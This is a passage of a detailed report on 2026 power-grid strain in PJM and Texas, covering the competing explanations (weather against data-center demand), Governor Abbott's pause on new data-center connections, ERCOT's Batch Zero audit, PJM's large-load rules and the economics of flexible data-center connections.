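Monitoring Analytics makes the most detailed case against data centers. In March, according to Utility Dive, it saw "clear warning signs" for reliability in PJM, largely because of data centers. Its main evidence is that PJM is buying less capacity than it needs. However, it put the shortfall for the year that includes summer 2026 at only about 210 MW, roughly 0.1% of demand on July 2. The shortfall grows to about 6,520 MW the following year. These figures are good evidence that data centers will make future summers riskier, but they explain little about the strain in July 2026.

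PJM attributed the record to the weather and the longer trend to data centers. Before July 2, spokesperson Daniel Lockwood said hot temperatures explained the high forecast. According to FactSet, PJM also forecasts that its peak will be 32 GW higher in 2030 than it was in 2024, and expects about 30 GW of the increase to come from data centers. The two explanations are compatible. The equally hot days in 2025 and 2026 support the weather explanation, while the data center explanation depends on forecasts that PJM's own executives have called bloated, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*.

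Energy Secretary Chris Wright blamed the Biden administration for the tight supply. Earlier plant closures and slow construction did reduce PJM's margin, but states, utilities and PJM made some of the decisions behind them. The closures and slow construction also don't explain why so many working plants broke down. The Trump administration wants data centers to grow quickly, so it has a reason to emphasize supply rather than demand.

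Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the department's emergency orders confirm that data centers are significantly increasing demand. The orders are weak evidence of this, since PJM would want access to data centers' generators in any shortage, whatever the cause, because few other customers have so much backup power in one place.

The data center industry said little about what caused the strain. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told E&E News that its members would work with grid operators and use backup power if directed. The industry's best defense is the experience in Texas, which shows that a grid with enough new supply can serve large new loads and still have power to spare.

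Supporters of renewable energy drew a similar lesson. Storrow called solar and batteries the big difference between Texas and the grids that struggled. Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, credited demand response, solar and wind with helping PJM meet its peak. EPRINC instead emphasized that coal and gas had supplied almost all the extra power PJM needed that week, while wind and solar output stayed flat at 7.5 GW. Both accounts can be true, because wind and solar supplied about 8% of PJM's power at the July 2 peak, but PJM couldn't have turned them up to meet the additional demand.

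Others wanted more attention paid to the heat itself. Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, told E&E News that even modest warming makes extreme heat much more frequent. Richard Glick, a former FERC chair, said the debate had focused on data centers, but grids also had to prepare for extreme weather. Evidence from July 1 and 2 suggests that a 2°F rise in temperature can add almost three times as much to PJM's peak as a year of data center growth.

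That ratio could change quickly. Mark Christie, another former FERC chair, praised PJM's performance in July but noted that Dominion has 70 GW of data center projects waiting to connect. He said PJM would have fallen far short of demand if all of them had been running during the July heat. Many of the projects will probably never be built, and Texas sites were using less than half of the power ERCOT had approved. But even a tenth of the 70 GW would be 7 GW, more than all the demand response PJM called on to get through July 2.

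## New limits on connecting data centers in Texas and PJM

Data center companies have asked to connect far more demand than Texas or PJM could serve. On August 3, 2026, twelve days after Texas set its demand record, Governor Greg Abbott halted new connections for large data centers until the state had audited the projects. PJM has been trying since 2025 to get new data centers to bring their own power supply or accept power cuts before other customers do. Both efforts have more to do with the number of projects waiting to connect than with the summer's heat.

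### The Texas moratorium

Abbott acted by letter, without a new law. He told ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), which regulates the state's utilities, to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any of them moved forward, and to refuse any project that failed to comply (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT postponed its next decisions that afternoon and stopped giving large data centers final approval to draw power.

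The order covers less than the word "moratorium" suggests:

| Type of site | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| Data centers and crypto mines already running | None |
| New data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more | No approval to draw power until ERCOT has verified them |
| New data centers and crypto mines of 25 to 75 MW | Can still connect through their local utility, but ERCOT asks about their effects on the community |
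| New factories and other large loads | Can still connect |
| Sites with no grid connection | Generally outside ERCOT's process |

The exempt medium-sized projects were planning to use more power than the halted projects closest to opening, although many of the exempt projects may never open. ERCOT (2026) told the PUCT on August 20 that 17 large sites had passed every step except its final approval, and that they would draw 6,608 MW at full size in about five years. Utilities had listed 157 medium-sized data centers and crypto mines totaling 8,766 MW.

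In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). State regulators had resumed reviewing those permits by November 18, two weeks after the election (Rains 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

The pause on grid connections still appears to be in force in early December. ERCOT plans to file its audit findings on December 10, a week before the PUCT meets, but the restrictions may continue after that. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January, criticized Abbott's pause in August because it could last as little as a day, and called for a moratorium until the legislature met. The legislature also convenes in January, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the PUCT to ask lawmakers for more authority over data centers.

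### Why Abbott acted in August

Abbott wrote that ERCOT was considering about 474 GW of connection requests, more than five times its record demand, and that growth on this scale could endanger the grid. He also complained that some data centers hadn't answered a state survey on their water and power use (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Only 17% had responded to a separate, mandatory survey on water, though ignoring it can be a misdemeanor (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

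The heat wave is a weak explanation for the order. ERCOT had more than 20 GW of spare capacity at the July 22 peak, and much of what Abbott asked about (tax breaks, water, noise and ownership) does not concern power supply during hot weather. Abbott had also ordered regulators on June 10 to make data centers pay for the infrastructure that serves them.

Politics explains the moratorium's timing better than the demand record does. A Fox News poll published the week before the order put Abbott only one percentage point ahead of Hinojosa, and other polls showed strong opposition to data centers. Abbott had been courting the industry the previous year. The record may have made his warning about the grid more persuasive, but there is little sign that it caused the moratorium.

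### What the audit checks

On June 18, a month before the record, the PUCT approved Batch Zero, a process for sorting serious projects from doubtful ones among loads of 75 MW or more. ERCOT had been studying these projects one at a time, which works badly when several would use the same spare capacity. In Batch Zero, it studies them together and works out how much power the grid can deliver to each.

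ERCOT had already planned to check developers' claims after telling them how it had classified their projects, according to The Texas Lawbook. Abbott's order moved the checks ahead of the final classification and added the questions about communities, so ERCOT would have done much of the "audit" anyway.

The main review checks whether a project is ready to build. Depending on how far along the project is, its developer may have to show a deed, lease or purchase option for the land, and attest that it has a confirmed customer, construction contracts and orders for equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive. The local utility confirms that the developer has put up financial security. ERCOT can also inspect sites due to start drawing power before April 2027.

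Developers must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which helps ERCOT find duplicates. A company that wants one 300 MW data center can apply at three sites and build at whichever gets power first. Its requests then add 900 MW to the queue.

ERCOT also needs a computer model of how each site will behave during a disturbance. Only about 18% of the first 290 models it reviewed were acceptable. The models matter because ERCOT has found that four groups of large loads could drop more than 3.2 GW of demand during a disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

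A project that fails this review or doesn't respond loses its place in Batch Zero. The community review is weaker. ERCOT will report what it learns and name companies that don't answer, but only in a confidential version of the report. That falls short of Abbott's promise to deny connection to any project that doesn't comply.

The delay will probably hurt small developers the most. A lawyer told Webb that one of them asked right after the order whether it could still recover its fee of $50,000 per megawatt if it dropped out. For a 100 MW site, that fee is $5 million. Larger companies can wait more easily. ERCOT obtained permission to keep studying advanced projects in the meantime, but it will miss its April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

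### Why requests exceed what companies will build

ERCOT's figures for April, which Data Center Frontier reported, show how few of the requests had become real demand:

| Status of large-load requests in ERCOT, April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Met the study requirements | 22.0 |
| Approved to draw power but not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed drawing power | 5.9 |
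| Total | 445.8 |

(The 5.9 GW is higher than the 4.4 GW that ERCOT observed in July, presumably because ERCOT calculated the two figures differently.)

Nearly three-quarters of the total had no supporting studies. Some developers file duplicate requests, and others secure land and apply for power before they have a customer or financing. Developers have good reason to apply early and ask for a lot, because projects in Batch Zero could take most of the power available until 2032, while later ones may wait years for new transmission lines.

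By late July ERCOT (2026) considered about 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero, but officials thought only about 65 GW of this was likely to be built by 2032, according to Webb. Even that would be hard to supply. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that Ascend Analytics, an energy consulting firm, estimated that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connections would not have matching generation by 2030. The obstacles include a shortage of gas turbines and the years it takes to develop and connect a power plant.

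### How much power Texas might need

The forecasts for peak demand in Texas differ enormously. The last column shows how much the peak would have to grow each year, on average, from the 2026 record of about 91 GW:

| Forecast | Peak demand | Year | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, April 2026 | 368 GW | 2032 | 46 GW |
| ERCOT, July 2026 | About 175 GW | 2032 | 14 GW |
| ERCOT long-term forecast, reported in September | 154 GW | 2035 | 7 GW |
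| Ascend Analytics | 120 GW | 2030 | 7 GW |

The Texas Tribune reported that regulators considered the April forecast almost certainly flawed. The 154 GW forecast, which Utility Dive reported alongside Ascend's, is hard to reconcile with ERCOT's July figure of 175 GW, because both can be right only if demand falls after 2032. ERCOT has withheld official forecasts while it changes how it counts data centers.

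Ascend's forecast is much lower partly because it accounts for the shortage of new power plants. If demand grew steadily toward 175 GW, it would reach about 147 GW in 2030, 27 GW more than Ascend expects.

The 65 GW of likely projects can be used as a rough check on ERCOT's 175 GW. If all of them were running at full power in 2032, they would raise the 2026 peak to about 156 GW, leaving 19 GW for growth in everything else. But in July, large loads in Texas were drawing only 46% of the power ERCOT had approved for them. At that rate, the new projects would raise the peak to about 121 GW. Sites tend to use more of their approved power as they fill up, so the projects would probably raise the peak to somewhere between 121 and 156 GW.

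Demand would have to grow quickly to reach even Ascend's forecast. The record for peak demand rose by less than 2 GW a year from 2023 to 2026, although the peak rose by 9.4 GW between July 2025 and July 2026.

The audit could help most with getting gas plants built. Investors won't build them for data centers that may not exist, and Walt Baum, the head of the gas generators' trade association, told The Texas Tribune that a better forecast would encourage construction by showing which projects are real. But the moratorium has delayed that forecast, because ERCOT wants to finish classifying the Batch Zero projects first.

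### The Texas law on cutting off large loads

In 2025, a year before the record, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which gave ERCOT a way to cut data centers' demand in an emergency. The law covers large loads, generally those of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts, with exceptions for some critical industrial and gas facilities. Before ordering blackouts, once it has used nearly all its other resources, ERCOT can have utilities tell large loads to run their backup generation or cut their use, but only if those loads have enough backup generation.

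A federal backup generation order can achieve the same reduction in demand, but it lasts for days or weeks, while the Texas law is permanent. The federal order requires a company to run its generators and protects it from penalties for exceeding pollution limits. The Texas law lets a company shut down its servers instead, but the state can't excuse it from federal pollution rules. The two can work together, as they could have in January, when ERCOT held a federal order during the winter storm.

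There was no emergency in the summer of 2026, and the requirement for cutoff equipment probably would have mattered little even if there had been one. The large loads that ERCOT observed grew by only about 300 MW from January to July, so most had connected too early for it to apply. The requirement will cover much more demand if even a small part of Batch Zero gets built.

### PJM's rules for new data centers

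PJM has less direct control than Texas, where one state regulates both the grid and the utilities. In August 2025 PJM proposed that new large loads could connect without paying for capacity when it expected a shortage, but would have their power cut before other customers. Data center companies objected that this singled them out. PJM then made the option voluntary, but in November none of a dozen competing plans won enough support from its members.

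PJM's board then chose its own plan in January 2026. A new large load could either bring new generation, which would get a faster connection process, or join a "connect and manage" program and have its power cut earlier when supply was tight. It is unclear how much of this plan PJM had made binding by December.

FERC has supported flexible connections but has not settled all of PJM's rules. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create new transmission services for data centers next to power plants, including some for customers that limit how much power they take from the grid or accept interruptions. In June 2026 it approved SPP's service for large loads that agree to cuts. It also ordered PJM to justify its existing rules for large loads.

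During the summer, PJM's closest equivalent to cutting power to data centers first was its backup generator procedure, which its members had approved eight days before the record. All these measures were mainly a response to the forecast growth of data centers, which had already left PJM's capacity auctions short of supply. The effort to fix the problem began before July 2, though that day made the problem more visible.

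In September the board of Loudoun County, the center of Virginia's Data Center Alley, voted to pause new data center applications, the trade publication DCD reported. Overloaded power lines there in July may have contributed to the decision, but counties also have other reasons to limit data centers, such as noise and land use.

### How few hours of cuts a flexible data center might need

Grids need enough power plants and lines to meet their highest demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. A data center that can cut its use during those hours can therefore connect before anyone builds new capacity for it. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that US grids could add 76 GW of constant demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by an average of 0.25%.

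Suppose a grid can serve 160 GW after setting aside reserves. The table shows how much new data centers would have to cut if they otherwise ran at full power all year:

| Hours per year | Other demand (GW) | Room for data centers (GW) | Cut needed from 5 GW of data centers | Cut needed from 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 159 | 1 | 4 GW | 9 GW |
| 20 | 157 | 3 | 2 GW | 7 GW |
| 30 | 156 | 4 | 1 GW | 6 GW |
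| 200 | 152 | 8 | None | 2 GW |
| 8,500 | 150 or less | 10 or more | None | None |

With 5 GW of data centers, the cuts total 60 hours a year and 110 GWh, or 0.25% of what the data centers would use in a year. In the worst hours, the data centers still keep a fifth of their power. If their power couldn't be cut, the grid would need another 4 GW of capacity for only those 60 hours.

The advantage shrinks as more data centers connect. Doubling their total to 10 GW raises the cuts to 260 hours and 810 gigawatt-hours, or 0.9% of their yearly use. Flexibility can allow more time to build power plants, but it can't replace them if demand keeps growing.

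PJM's experience in 2026 suggests that the hours would be few. By mid-October, it had called on demand response on nine days. At eight hours a day, as on July 2, that comes to 72 hours, or 0.8% of the year. At least five of those days were in the spring or fall repair season, so an agreement that covered only summer afternoons would have missed more than half of them.

Texas also allows flexible connections. Under Batch Zero, customers can connect if they let ERCOT reduce their use when local lines are full, according to the American Public Power Association. This helps where the lines can't carry enough power, as in much of West Texas, even if the state as a whole has power to spare.

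### Objections to flexible connection

Data center operators worry more about the worst case than about the average number of hours their power is cut. A winter storm could bring cuts on several days in a row, and a company that has promised constant service can't tell its customers in advance when to expect them. Lenders may also charge more if nobody can predict how often a site will lose power.

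Idle equipment is expensive too. If an AI data center has $30 million of equipment per megawatt and replaces it every five years, each idle hour costs about $685 per megawatt, and 72 idle hours cost about $49,000. A year of capacity at PJM's latest auction price costs more, about $119,000 per megawatt. If PJM excused a flexible site from paying for capacity, as it proposed in 2025, the site could save money even if it shut down completely for 72 hours. Lost sales would add to the cost of shutting down, while backup generators or moving work to another region would reduce it. The largest benefit of being flexible may be that the site can open years earlier.

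The industry's complaint about unfair treatment is stronger if the grid operator requires data centers to cut their power use but not a new factory that uses as much, and weaker if a site chose a flexible connection in return for an earlier start. Texas's law applies to large loads in general, while Abbott's pause applies specifically to data centers and crypto mines.

Others doubt, with good reason, that data center operators will keep their promises. In the summer of 2025, MISO's emergency capacity and PJM's demand response both delivered less than expected. A data center may also be harder to cut off once it has opened and thousands of businesses rely on it. Promises to bring new supply are doubtful too, since a data center can be ready years before its power plant.

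Texas requires equipment that lets the utility cut a data center's power itself. This deals with part of the problem because the grid operator doesn't have to rely on the company to act, but it works only if the utility tests the equipment and is willing to use it. A grid operator could also limit a site to the power the grid can reliably supply until the promised plant is running. Without one of these safeguards, planners would be counting on cuts that might not happen, and other customers could lose power instead.
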